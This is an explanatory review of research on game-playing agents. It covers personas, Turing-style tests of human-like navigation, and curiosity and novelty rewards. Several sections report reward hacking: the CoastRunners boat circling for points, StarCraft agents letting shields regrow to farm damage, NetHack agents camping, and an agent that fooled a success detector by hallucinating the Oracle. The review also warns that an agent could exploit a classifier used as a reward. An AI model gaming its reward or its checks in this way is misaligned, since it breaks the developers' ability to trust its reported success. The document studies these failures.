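Holmgård and colleagues based the four personas on their own experience as designers and didn't compare them with human players in the 2018 experiments. They had made such a comparison in the first MiniDungeons, a simpler game, where they recorded 38 people playing ten levels each. Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues (2016), in *Evolving Models of Player Decision Making*, measured how well an agent's play agrees with a person's in three ways:

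- Action agreement: the researchers put the agent into each situation the person faced and count how often it chooses the same next move.
- Tactical agreement: they let the agent play on until it reaches a monster, potion, treasure or exit, and check whether the person went to the same one next.
- Strategic agreement: they compare totals for the whole level, including monsters fought, treasures collected and actions taken, and whether the player survived and reached the exit.

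Whether a detour counts as disagreement depends on the measure. If an agent and a person both go to a treasure in the tower but walk round a pillar on different sides, they disagree on some actions but agree on tactics. If they visit the same places in opposite orders, they can agree perfectly on strategy while disagreeing on tactics.

The researchers compared the personas with "clones", agents evolved to reproduce people's recorded play. A small set of personas captured the players' styles as well as the clones did. This is encouraging for designers who have no recordings, although it doesn't show that either kind of agent was very close to a person. MiniDungeons is also a tiny game in which the whole level is visible from the start, so players don't need to explore to find out what it contains.

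Other researchers have looked for measures that work across games. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) treats style as a neglected part of intelligence and observes that AI research concentrates on rational decision-making, partly because it is easy to measure. Lin's measure sorts the situations in a game into a limited set of discrete states and uses them to compare how players decide, so a researcher doesn't have to list treasures and monsters in advance. However, a designer who knows that two players have different styles still doesn't know what either of them wants.

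### Players with several motives

PathOS, a tool for predicting how players will move through a level, gives each simulated player several motives with different weights. These weights can describe people who fall between player types. For example, a player who values seeing a tower at 0.50 and each step at −0.01 will take a 20-step detour to see it, but not a 200-step detour.

Khaleque, Cook and Gow (2025), in *Using Exploratory Agents to Evaluate Game Environments*, credit PathOS with showing that simulated paths can reduce the work of playtesting. But they argue that PathOS and its successor, PathOS+, model navigation better than the reasons for exploring. Their own agent scores the places it sees from 0 to 1, using rules based on a theory of level design. It scores a landmark by its size relative to the largest one it has seen, and gives a high score to large objects that might be hiding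 something. It would therefore visit a ruined tower even if the tower were empty. The agent visits the highest-scoring place, discounts it afterwards, and looks around again. It goes to the end of the level only when it has nothing left to visit.

To test the agent, the researchers built 25 levels meant to be engaging and made a duller version of each, mostly by bunching the objects on one side. Forty people compared 14 of the pairs and agreed with the researchers' intentions 83% of the time. The share of the level that the agent covered also distinguished the two kinds. However, the participants only saw pictures from above and didn't play the levels. The researchers also used the same theory to design the levels and the agent, which made the agent more likely to tell the two kinds apart. The experiment supports using the agent to compare layouts, but it doesn't show that people explore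 as the agent does.

### Wrong for which player?

Players differ so much that an objective is misspecified only relative to a particular kind of player or use. The Runner's utility function fits a player who wants to finish quickly but poorly fits one who collects treasure. The reverse is true of the Treasure Collector's function, so replacing a speed objective with a more adventurous one doesn't make an agent more like players in general.

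A studio can't solve the problem by aiming for the average player either. If half of the players on the invented map take 60 steps and the other half climb the tower and take 80, the average is 70, which nobody takes. To estimate how many people will see the tower, the studio needs several kinds of agent in the right proportions. It can't get those proportions from the utility functions, so it has to observe players, as the researchers did in Shinobi Valley.

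## Whether observers can tell a goal-seeking agent from a human player

A speed-trained agent, a speedrunner and an ordinary player in a hurry might all run a character straight to the gate. Observers can't tell them apart by the route, but they might be able to by the way the character moves. Researchers have studied this with versions of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the original test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In the game versions, judges usually watch the play without asking questions.

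### The Navigation Turing Test

In their 2021 test, Devlin and colleagues used the two agents they had trained to cross the Ninja Theory map quickly and safely. Both agents received their own position, the distance and direction of the goal, and the average depth of the scene in front of them. The "symbolic" agent received nothing else, while the "hybrid" agent also received a 32-by-32-pixel depth image. The group expected this image to make the hybrid agent's movement more human-like, because people steer by what they see.

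Seven people supplied 140 recordings for comparison. The players ranged from casual to advanced, but all knew the map and the task well, and a mini-map showed them which of the 16 possible locations held the goal. The researchers switched off attacks and special abilities, so people and agents could only move. They started each clip when the character landed on the main map. They also cut the last one to three seconds from the human clips, because the players stood still while stopping the recording.

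Sixty company employees acted as judges, in two groups of 30. Each judge watched ten pairs of videos side by side and chose the video in each pair that seemed more likely to show a human. Six pairs compared a person with an agent, and four compared the two agents with each other. Judges correctly identified the person 84% of the time when the other player was the hybrid agent and 77% of the time when it was the symbolic agent, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

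The hybrid agent was thus slightly easier than the symbolic agent to tell from a person, yet judges found it more human-like when they compared the two directly. They preferred the hybrid agent 78% of the time if they had already seen it beside people, and 62% of the time if they had seen the symbolic agent beside people. The group suggests that how human an agent looks to a judge may depend on what else the judge has watched.

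### Classifiers in place of judges

A developer who changes an agent every day can't assemble 60 people to judge each version. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained six neural networks to do the judging, and called the result the automated Navigation Turing Test. The networks learned from recordings labeled "human" or "agent", not from the judges' answers. The researchers then tested them on the clips the judges had seen, which came from different players and different versions of the agents than the training recordings.

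| What the network received | Agreement with judges, person against agent | Agreement with judges, hybrid against symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85% | 48% |
| Positions, in sequence | 85% | 40% |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63% | 23% |
| Video frames, in sequence | 77% | 43% |
| The whole path, drawn from above | 58% | 53% |
| The whole video, squeezed into one image | 72% | 48% |

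The 85% agreement is limited evidence that the networks model human judgment. In every pair of a person and an agent, most judges correctly identified the person, so a network could agree with the majority just by identifying the person too. The best networks used only the character's positions, which the judges never saw as numbers. The networks also only weakly predicted how many judges would agree on a given pair, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best.

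When both clips showed agents, the judges' opinion was the only standard for a right answer, and the networks matched it about as often as guessing would, or less often. There were only eight such pairs, so the exact percentages mean little. A developer could use these networks to check whether an agent is still recognizable as a machine, but not to tell which of two versions is more human-like. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using the networks' output as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit the networks' weaknesses instead of moving like a person.

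### An agent that passed

Two years later, Milani and colleagues watched recordings of both agents and noticed that they swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. They penalized the hybrid agent for these faults, as described earlier. The penalty for hitting a wall, for example, was 0.05, five times the penalty for a step. They also let the agent turn by six different angles to each side instead of three.

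The judges this time were Mechanical Turk workers. Each watched six pairs of clips, with one clip of a person and one of an agent in each pair, and chose the one that "navigates more like a human would in the real world".

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid with movement penalties and finer turning | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

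An accuracy of 0.83 means five correct answers out of six, and 0.50 means three. Only the new agent passed the group's test, which required the confidence interval for the median accuracy to include 0.50, the accuracy expected from guessing.

Speed doesn't explain the difference, since all three agents needed about 60 steps to reach the goal after training. Milani and colleagues say a step lasts around 5 seconds, but they also equate 60 steps with about 12 seconds, or 0.2 seconds per step. The shorter length must be correct, because the 2021 study equates 210 steps with about 50 seconds, or 0.24 seconds per step. Perhaps Milani and colleagues meant five steps per second.

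The result is solid for the clips tested, but all 92 judges saw the same six pairs, so the tight confidence interval does not cover how people would judge the agent's other behavior. The researchers also changed the penalties and the turning angles together, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

Even so, the agent that passed had the same speed objective as the agents that failed. It received an additional penalty for dawdling and no reward for seeing anything, so it had no curiosity. Observers apparently recognized the earlier agents by how they moved, not by their focus on reaching the goal. An agent that walked smoothly past the ruined tower might well pass the same test, while one that climbed the tower but kept bumping into the walls might not.

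### The judges' reasons

The judges also explained each choice in their own words. *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) had already studied such explanations for an agent that passed a Turing test. Milani and colleagues started from that paper's categories and sorted 395 explanations from the studies of the hybrid agent and the new agent.

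Judges most often cited smooth movement when they found a clip human-like, and it made up about 40% of their reasons. Jerky movement made up an even larger share of their reasons for finding a clip machine-like. Judges also often mentioned whether a character seemed to have a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings, and they saw a character as more human the more it did either.

Responding to the surroundings sounds closer to curiosity. It included staying on a path, picking up useful items and exploring. One judge complained that a character ignored all the health and magic items. Judges with four or fewer correct answers out of six cited this responsiveness as a sign of a human player more often than judges with five or six. The researchers suspect that the less accurate judges saw interactions with the environment that weren't there.

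Splitting the judges by accuracy meant that the two groups had largely watched different agents, because judges of the new agent had a harder task and mostly fell into the less accurate group. This is less of a concern because judges gave similar proportions of reasons for both agents.

One of the mistaken judges picked the character on the more obvious route as the human, because the other took "the longest possible one" and "A human generally would take the easiest route." The human player was actually the one on the long route. This is a single case, and nobody knows why the player went that way.

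The tallies can't show how often judges thought about curiosity, because the coding guide counted deliberate exploration as goal-directed behavior but listed the word "explore" as a keyword for responsiveness. Some judges also seem to have answered different questions. Of the 53 explanations that the researchers checked for this, 11 were clearly about how people play games, two were about how people walk in real life, and 40 could have meant either. One judge pointed out that a person in the real world would be unlikely to jump from such a height.

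### Why the clips could not reveal curiosity

In the 2023 study, clips averaged 15.3 seconds for the hybrid agent and 8.3 seconds for the symbolic agent. At 0.2 seconds per step, the 20-step visit to the ruined tower would take four seconds, so a player could have fitted it into a clip. But the judges had little chance of seeing a longer look around, and they would probably never have seen a player wander off for a minute, because Milani and colleagues left out videos that were too long.

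The players also had little reason to explore, because they had a goal to reach and already knew the map. Milani and colleagues told judges to assume that the human "is a competent player and knows the map," so a sensible judge would expect a person to take a fairly direct route.

The task was suitable for testing navigation. Milani and colleagues chose it because players in Ninja Theory's team combat game constantly run from one place to another. But the test compared incurious agents with people who had no reason to be curious, so its result doesn't show whether people explore a great deal or hardly at all in other situations.

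### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of the more recent tests still measure how well an agent moves or fights. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced agents that could act only through short sequences of movement learned from people. The agents controlled a simulated robot hand that opened a door, hammered a nail, twirled a pen and moved a ball. Judges easily recognized conventional agents but struggled to distinguish the new ones from people. A follow-up with 22 judges, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), found that pen twirling was the hardest task to judge because the judges often found no reliable clue. Tasks like pen twirling leave no room to explore, so they don't show whether an agent explores like a person.

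*AVA* (2025) tested longer-range decisions in the strategy game StarCraft II. The paper reports seven judges but lists eight, and they didn't know which kind of agent they were rating. Agents based on a vision-language model, which processes images and text, averaged 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5. Agents trained by reinforcement learning scored much lower, and expert judges criticized them for exploiting quirks of the game. The scores covered coherent reasoning and avoidance of such exploits as well as similarity to people, so they partly measured good play.

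In a study at the game company Electronic Arts, *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people played against the agents instead of watching clips. In the shooting game they played, two teams of two fight to hold a randomly placed zone. The computer team used hand-written rules, a single trained network, or a language model that chose among trained skills. Nine of the 15 people chose the language-model team as the most human-like, but even that team averaged 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness, below the neutral score of 3.

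Some players thought opponents that went straight to the zone seemed like machines. One wrote that the rule-based team behaved "as if they immediately knew where it was from the start", whereas people needed a moment to find it. Another thought the single-network team was artificial because it never pushed for the objective. These players expected a human opponent to pursue the goal but to have to look for it first. In the navigation test, the mini-map had removed the need to look.

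One player chose the language-model team partly because it didn't seem to know at once where the zone was, but all the agents received the distance to the zone. People can evidently think an agent is searching when it isn't, so judges asked to recognize curiosity may be misled in the same way.

*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) lists idle and irrelevant actions among 13 obstacles to making human-like agents. For example, players may stop in a city to admire the buildings. In Diablo, players whose character has an item that leaves a trail of ice may run in patterns to draw shapes with it. Algorithms designed to make an agent play well would probably treat such behavior as noise.

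The paper's experiment doesn't test for this behavior. It trains a neural network to distinguish people from a computer opponent in Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a turn-based combat game, using up to 250 successive states of a match. The network achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method. But its inputs were mainly combat statistics and battlefield maps, so it may have identified people by how they fought. It also learned to recognize only one kind of computer opponent.

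### A test of curiosity

A better test would put people and agents on a map that neither had seen, with no deadline and no instruction to reach the gate. Both would know the controls, and the agents would receive no coordinates or directions that the people lacked. The people would all be paid the same amount, whether or not they finished. Lidayan and colleagues met several of these conditions in Crafter, which generates a new map for every episode. However, their agents had trained in the game for a million steps, and they compared exploration scores without asking judges which players looked human.

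The sessions would have to be long because human players often skip a single tower too. In Shinobi Valley, each attraction drew fewer than half of the players. Suppose a map has ten towers, each attracting 40% of players. If the visits were independent, only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of players would skip all ten. Real visits aren't independent, since some people ignore every side path, but an agent that passed ten towers without stopping would still stand out more than one that passed a single tower. Judges would also need to see several sessions from each agent to tell whether its habits varied as people's do.

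The experimenters could replay every route with the same smooth animation so that judges don't base their decisions on jerky turns. The judges would then have to rely only on where the character chose to go, where it stopped and what it returned to. The experimenters could also add a new object partway through and see which characters turned aside to look. Devlin and colleagues and Milani and colleagues both note that judges in the original Turing test could intervene. But Milani and colleagues warn that when judges play alongside the characters, some concentrate on the game and neglect the judging.

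An agent could still pass as a person by copying human detours without being interested in anything it found. Giving both agents and humans a complete map halfway through would again help separate visits that serve the goal from visits made for their own sake.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned goal. The agents kept written memories, but the island reset every hour. They climbed hills, built towers, spelled words in blocks and set up a form of bowling. Their behavior varied a good deal. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, while one never climbed any of the raised platforms and spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures.

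The agents' behavior was far more varied than running to a gate, but it hasn't yet been tested for human-likeness. A language model scored the recordings for signs of play, using examples of ordinary human play as the standard. A Turing test would require people to play on the island and human judges to compare the results. The instructions also described the agents as curious and easily bored, so their wandering was partly a response to that description. Five more agents ran without it.

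Climbing the Spire gave the agents no new information, because every observation already listed the position, shape and color of every object. They climbed anyway, and often went back to beat their own height records, which looks more like a taste for challenges than curiosity about the view.

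## Adding rewards for attractions and for novelty

The agents on the simulated island were language models, so the experimenters could tell them in writing that they were curious. An agent trained by reinforcement learning responds only to its reward, so a designer who wants it to look around has to reward it for that. The designer can give points for particular attractions, or for anything the agent hasn't seen before.

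### Points for attractions

On the invented map, visiting the ruined tower adds 0.20 in step penalties. A bonus of 0.25 at the top is enough to send the agent up, because the tower route then returns 0.45 and the direct route 0.40. This works as intended if the agent can collect the bonus only once.

Suppose instead that a coin worth 0.05 near the start keeps reappearing, so the agent can collect it every 4 steps. Each pickup nets 0.01 after 0.04 in step penalties, so 250 pickups in a 1,000-step episode net 2.50. Running to the gate nets only 0.40 and ends the episode. If the agent knows how many steps remain, its best plan is to collect coins for 940 steps and run to the gate in the last 60, for a total of 2.75. Without a time limit, its best plan is to keep collecting coins indefinitely.

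Discounting doesn't necessarily help. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Devlin and colleagues used, collecting coins forever is worth about 0.61 at the start, compared with about 0.25 for the direct route. Lowering the coin's reward to 0.03 does help, because each return visit would then lose 0.01 and the agent would take the coin at most once, in passing. A difference of only 0.02 in the coin's reward, which the designer probably guessed, therefore determines whether the agent heads for the gate or ignores it.

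### CoastRunners

The boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners was collecting a reward of this kind. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. While circling, the agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but none of this reduced its score enough to matter.

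DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Under potential-based shaping without discounting, the agent would have earned nothing by circling back to where it started.

Dharna and colleagues point out that the reward alone did not cause the failure. If the course designers had placed the targets differently, or left out the lagoon, the same score would probably have produced a boat that raced. A reward that works on one level may therefore fail on another.

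An opponent can also supply the points. Researchers rewarded StarCraft II agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regrew. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, the agents learned to stop before killing these units, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again.

### NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. To win, the player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's own score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

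A 2021 competition ranked programs by how often they won and then by their median score. Since no program came close to winning, the median score determined the ranking. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" in the early levels and kill monsters over and over.

The organisers' account is less clear about whether the agents learned this. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that many teams raised their scores but descended less, and that some deliberately kept their characters near the surface. The three best programs were hand-written and did not learn. Two of the neural entries seem to have stayed mostly on the first level, but one used hand-written rules to choose among its skills and trained a network only for fighting, so its programmers probably decided that it should stay there.

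The ranking gave the teams good reason to be cautious. The game assigned each character a role, and weak roles such as Tourist and Healer pulled the median down. Staying near the surface protected these characters from dangerous monsters, but it probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because characters that don't explore run out of food. People competing on a score evidently exploit it much as a learning algorithm does.

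The score is of some use as a guide, because good players tend to score highly. The lowest possible winning score is 12,200, and winning human runs average 6.98 million. But the winning program's median was 5,300, and at that level a program can raise its score a good deal without getting nearer to the amulet. Hambro and colleagues suggest rewarding specific achievements instead. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language-model agents on the NetHack score, also reports a separate measure of progress because the two don't always match.

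### Paying only once

The simplest fix is to reward the agent for each attraction only once per episode. The agent would then get 0.05 in total from the coin and have no reason to wait for it to come back.

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used several rewards of this kind. Pokémon Red is a role-playing game in which the player walks between towns, trains creatures and fights the leaders of "gyms". The agent earned 2 points for each event, such as winning an important battle, and 0.005 for each map coordinate it hadn't yet visited in the episode. The group then varied the reward for coordinates:

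| Reward per new coordinate | Runs that beat the first gym | Average coordinates visited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35 |
| 0.005 | 99% | 4,275 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 3,284 |

Without the reward for new coordinates, the agent hardly left its starting point. At the normal rate, 400 new coordinates earned as much reward as one event. At ten times that rate, 40 were enough, and the agent rarely won the battle it needed to progress. Given longer episodes of a fixed length, an agent trained with the larger reward reached the second gym's city, but it avoided battles and menus to save its steps for walking. Rewarding each coordinate only once prevents farming, but the designer still has to choose a suitable reward size.

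The same agents also received a reward for regaining health, with no limit on how often they could collect it. When they started with the creature Bulbasaur, they learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Each creature could drain health from the other, so the battles went on almost indefinitely. The Bulbasaur agents healed about 399 times per run, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle. None of the Bulbasaur runs reached the next city, but 26% did without the healing reward. For the other starting creatures, removing the reward generally made performance worse.

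A one-time reward also depends on detecting the visit correctly. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down in NetHack. It was recorded as succeeding in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods, but it had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. This made the agent's character hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changed at random, and eventually one beside it looked like the Oracle. The program that detected success checked only appearance, so it counted this as reaching the Oracle.

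One-time rewards don't remove the preference for speed either. In another experiment, Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first creature, and it consistently took Charmander. Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader, but reaching it takes one more action, so the reward for choosing a creature arrives one step later. Squirtle's advantage in battle comes more than 3,000 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward that distant counts for about 0.01% of its full value, so the one-step delay outweighed it.

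### A time budget

Another fix is to give the agent a deadline instead of penalizing each step. The agent may take any route that reaches the gate in time, and it tries to collect as many points as possible on the way. Mathematicians call this the orienteering problem, after the sport in which competitors navigate between checkpoints. In this problem, each checkpoint's points count only once.

Suppose that the invented map has three attractions beside the 60-step road, and that the agent returns to the road after each one. The tower adds 20 steps and is worth 3 points, a waterfall adds 30 and is worth 4, and an old well adds 15 and is worth 2. If S is the set of attractions the agent visits, vᵢ the value of each, cᵢ the steps it adds and B the budget, the problem is to

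maximise Σ vᵢ subject to 60 + Σ cᵢ ≤ B

where both sums run over S. With a budget of 100 steps, the agent has 40 to spare. The tower and the well together take 35 and are worth 5 points, which is better than the waterfall alone. Adding the waterfall to either of them would take at least 45. The best plan is therefore to visit the tower and the well and arrive at step 95.

Small changes in the budget can change the whole plan:

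| Budget | Best plan | Points | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Tower | 3 | 80 |
| 90 | Waterfall | 4 | 90 |
| 100 | Tower and well | 5 | 95 |
| 105 | Waterfall and well | 6 | 105 |
| 110 | Tower and waterfall | 7 | 110 |
| 125 | All three | 9 | 125 |

An agent with 105 steps skips the tower, while an agent with 100 visits it. The two have the same preferences, though someone watching might conclude that the first likes towers less.

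A step penalty can't reproduce all of these plans. Suppose the agent loses p points per step. The tower is worth visiting if p is below 3/20, or 0.15, and the waterfall and the well are each worth visiting if p is below about 0.133. Between these values the agent visits only the tower, and below 0.133 it visits all three and arrives at step 125. No value of p makes visiting only the tower and the well the single best plan, because under a penalty, whether one attraction is worth visiting doesn't depend on the others. Under a budget, each visit leaves fewer steps for the other attractions.

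The budget also removes the pressure to hurry. Arriving at step 95 is no better than arriving at step 100, so the agent could use the five spare steps to look down the well. A budget suits a player with half an hour before dinner better than a step penalty does, because that player only needs to finish in time.

In practice, the agent has to observe how much time is left to tell whether it can still visit the waterfall. The number of possible sets of attractions doubles with each one added, so 20 attractions give more than a million. On a real map, the time a visit takes also depends on what the agent visits before and after it, since two neighbouring ruins take less time together than separately. Pleines and colleagues made the time limit depend on progress. Their agents began with 10,240 steps and received another 2,048 for each event, so an agent that only wandered soon ran out of time.

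### Three ways to measure novelty

To give points for attractions, somebody has to list them and decide how many points each is worth, which is a lot of work in a large open world. A curiosity reward doesn't need a list, because the program computes the reward from the agent's own experience.

The oldest method is to count visits. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define the novelty of a state s as

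R = −log(N(s) / ΣN)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has observed that state and ΣN is the total number of observations. Suppose an agent has made 100 observations, 20 of them at a fork in the road and one at the top of the tower. The fork is worth −log(0.20), or about 1.6, and the tower −log(0.01), or about 4.6. The reward falls if the agent keeps going back to the tower. If it spends the next 900 observations elsewhere, the tower's reward rises to about 6.9, and it becomes attractive again.

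Counting visits to each state works on a small grid, where the agent returns to the same state many times. It works badly on screen images because a single changed pixel makes a new state, so nearly every image has a count of one.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced a method for images in 2017. It rewards the agent when it fails to predict what it will see next. Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023), in *Cautious Curiosity*, restate its equations, which amount to four steps:

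1. An encoder network turns the current screen s into a list of numbers, φ(s).
2. A second network receives the encoded versions of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training it to guess well teaches the encoder to keep the details that the agent's actions affect and to drop others.
3. A third network predicts the encoding of the next screen from φ(s) and the action.
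4. When the next screen s′ arrives, the reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the result, ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

The first time the agent climbs the tower, the third network has not trained on stairs and makes large errors, so the agent earns a large reward. The network trains on what the agent sees, and after enough climbs it can predict the view from each step, so the reward falls towards zero.

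In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues proposed a simpler method called random network distillation. A network f with fixed random weights turns each screen s into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen, and the reward is its error, ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖². The error is small for familiar screens and large for unfamiliar ones, so it works like a reward based on visit counts, except that it is also small for new screens that resemble earlier ones.

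The benefit of rewarding novelty can be modest. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software for training agents on the game, agents playing a monk in one task reached dungeon level 5.0 on average with random network distillation and 4.2 without it. When agents trained on the game's score, the method raised the monk's average score from 748 to 780, or about 4%.

### The noisy television

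A well-known problem with rewarding prediction errors is that an agent can get stuck watching something unpredictable. A television showing random static keeps producing errors, so the agent may stay in front of it for good. Google's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that did this. It explains that Pathak's method rewards visits to new places only indirectly, through the surprise they cause. The agent will turn to another source of surprise if that is easier to get.

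The second step of Pathak's method offers some protection. Leaves moving in the wind don't reveal which button the agent pressed, so the encoder can learn to ignore them. This fails if the agent has a television's remote control, because the picture then reveals whether the agent pressed the button. The encoder learns to represent the picture, but the next channel is still unpredictable. Random network distillation doesn't predict the next screen, and it will eventually learn the pictures on a television with only a few channels, but a television that keeps showing new pictures can still distract the agent.

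Peter Whidden's Pokémon agent had the same problem, with no television involved. The program kept shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and compared each new screen with them. If no copy was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

This helped the agent leave the starting room quickly. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that it then became fixated on one part of the starting town, with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The animations combined in so many ways that the agent kept seeing screens that counted as new, and watching them was easier than walking to the next town.

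Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations no longer counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. But a higher threshold also hides small differences that matter, such as an item lying on the grass.

Pleines and colleagues, including Whidden, rewarded new coordinates instead of new screens. Flowers can't move the agent to a new coordinate, so they no longer earn it a reward. But the reward is the same whatever is at the coordinate. Suppose a new coordinate on the invented map earns 0.02, each step loses 0.01, and the tower stands at the end of a ten-step path. The agent earns 0.20 on the way there and nothing on the way back, and the 20 steps lose 0.20, so the visit breaks even. A 20-step loop through an empty field, with a new coordinate at every step, nets 0.20, so the agent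 would explore the field instead of visiting the tower.

### Which curiosity reward is best

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six curiosity rewards in simulation. They wrote a program that generates environments that vary in the number of places, the connections between them and the amount of randomness. The table describes each reward and gives an example of what it might favor on the invented map.

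| Reward | What it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Places the agent has rarely visited | The tower, or an equally unvisited corner of a field |
| Surprise | Outcomes the agent thought unlikely | A staircase that sometimes collapses |
| Information gain | Outcomes that change the agent's model of the environment | The first few climbs, until it knows where the stairs lead |
| Empowerment | Places where its actions have many different and predictable results | A crossroads, rather than a tower with one way down |
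| Maximum occupancy | Unlikely outcomes together with a varied choice of actions | Walking round the ruin a different way each time |
| Successor-predecessor exploration | Places that are hard to reach from anywhere but the present position | The top of the tower, once the agent is on the stairs |

The researchers judged each agent by how many places it had discovered after a certain number of steps, how accurate its model of the environment was, and how evenly it had spread its visits. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovery and accuracy, and novelty was best for even visits. The ranking depended strongly on the environment. An agent that combined novelty and information gain always came close to the best result, and it also did very well at collecting ordinary rewards.

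These agents knew exactly which place they were in and only had to learn how the places were connected. They did not have to decide whether two screens showed the same flowers, which was the difficulty for Whidden's agent.

Mantiuk and colleagues recommend a different combination. They tested novelty, information gain and empowerment on a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode. The agent started in a corner and had to pass between walls and lava to get out. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slide, and often slid into the lava. It died many times before it learned that the sliding was random. In principle, information gain should avoid the television trap, since an agent learns nothing more from static once it has learned that the picture is random.

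The agent that sought only empowerment stayed where it started and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it recognised the ice as uncontrollable, and made more discoveries per death. When the group repeated the experiment with agents that learned from images, the pattern was similar but weaker.

The two studies disagree partly because Mantiuk and colleagues counted deaths, while the three standards in the larger study did not include them. Repeated deaths may not matter to a studio that wants an agent to find every hole in a map, but even one death in the lava could be unacceptable for a companion character.

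### Curiosity in game testing

Zhou and colleagues argue that agents trained to win as quickly as possible make poor testers because they leave much of a game unseen. For example, an agent that runs straight to a gate will never discover that players fall through the stairs of a tower because the stairs have no collision. Several groups have therefore rewarded agents for novelty to make them cover more of a game.

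A purely curious tester has the opposite problem, since it may spend its time in corners that no player would visit. *Automatic Gameplay Testing and Validation with Curiosity-Conditioned Proximal Trajectories*, from the Electronic Arts research group SEED, describes an agent that combines a curiosity reward with imitation of expert players, so it explores methodically but stays near routes that people have taken. In a three-dimensional test environment, it covered more ground and found more bugs than the methods the group compared it with. On the invented map, if the expert walked along the road, such an agent might try the fences, ditches and walls beside the road before the far side of the mountains.

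Zhou and colleagues wanted their own agent to look human as well. They started from a psychological theory that people are most curious about things they partly understand, and lose interest in what is completely familiar or completely strange. Their agent uses Pathak's prediction error, P, but compares it with a threshold, ψ. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is

r = P if P is below ψ, and r = 2ψ − P if it is above

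If the threshold is 10, an error of 4 gives a reward of 4, an error of 10 gives 10, an error of 16 gives only 4, and an error of 25 gives -5. The threshold rises at every step by the amount the encoded screen has changed, a stand-in for the knowledge the agent has gained.

This may protect the agent from random noise at first, but that seems unlikely to last. The threshold never falls, and a flickering television would raise it particularly fast. Unless the program resets the threshold, it will eventually exceed any error the agent makes, and the reward will become ordinary prediction error again. The researchers also chose the exact shape of the formula themselves, since the psychological evidence came from a questionnaire and included no equation.

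The group made one-minute videos of the cautious agent, three other kinds of agent and three average human players playing Super Mario Bros. One hundred people recruited online rated how human each player looked. According to Zhou and colleagues, the cautious agent was more believable than the other agents and remained competitive. This supports using it for that game, but one-minute videos can't show whether it would treat a long side path as a person does.

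*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that improve without human help, used curiosity to find out how unfamiliar games work. Its search method could also suit a tester. The agent's reward for a screen is 1 minus the screen's similarity to its closest match in memory. The program clears this memory at the start of every episode, and the agents often learned a single route to one rewarding event, such as entering a new area. To get more variety, the researchers trained agents in generations. Each generation's memory started with the screens that earlier generations had found, so its agents earned nothing for finding them again.

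A model that processes images and text then used the recordings with the highest rewards to write a guide to the game. With the guides, the agents completed up to 22% more tasks in some games, but in the worst case performance dropped by 30%. Curiosity was good for producing recordings to review, but not for identifying what was important in them. The recordings mixed useful discoveries with noise, and the model could not always distinguish the two.

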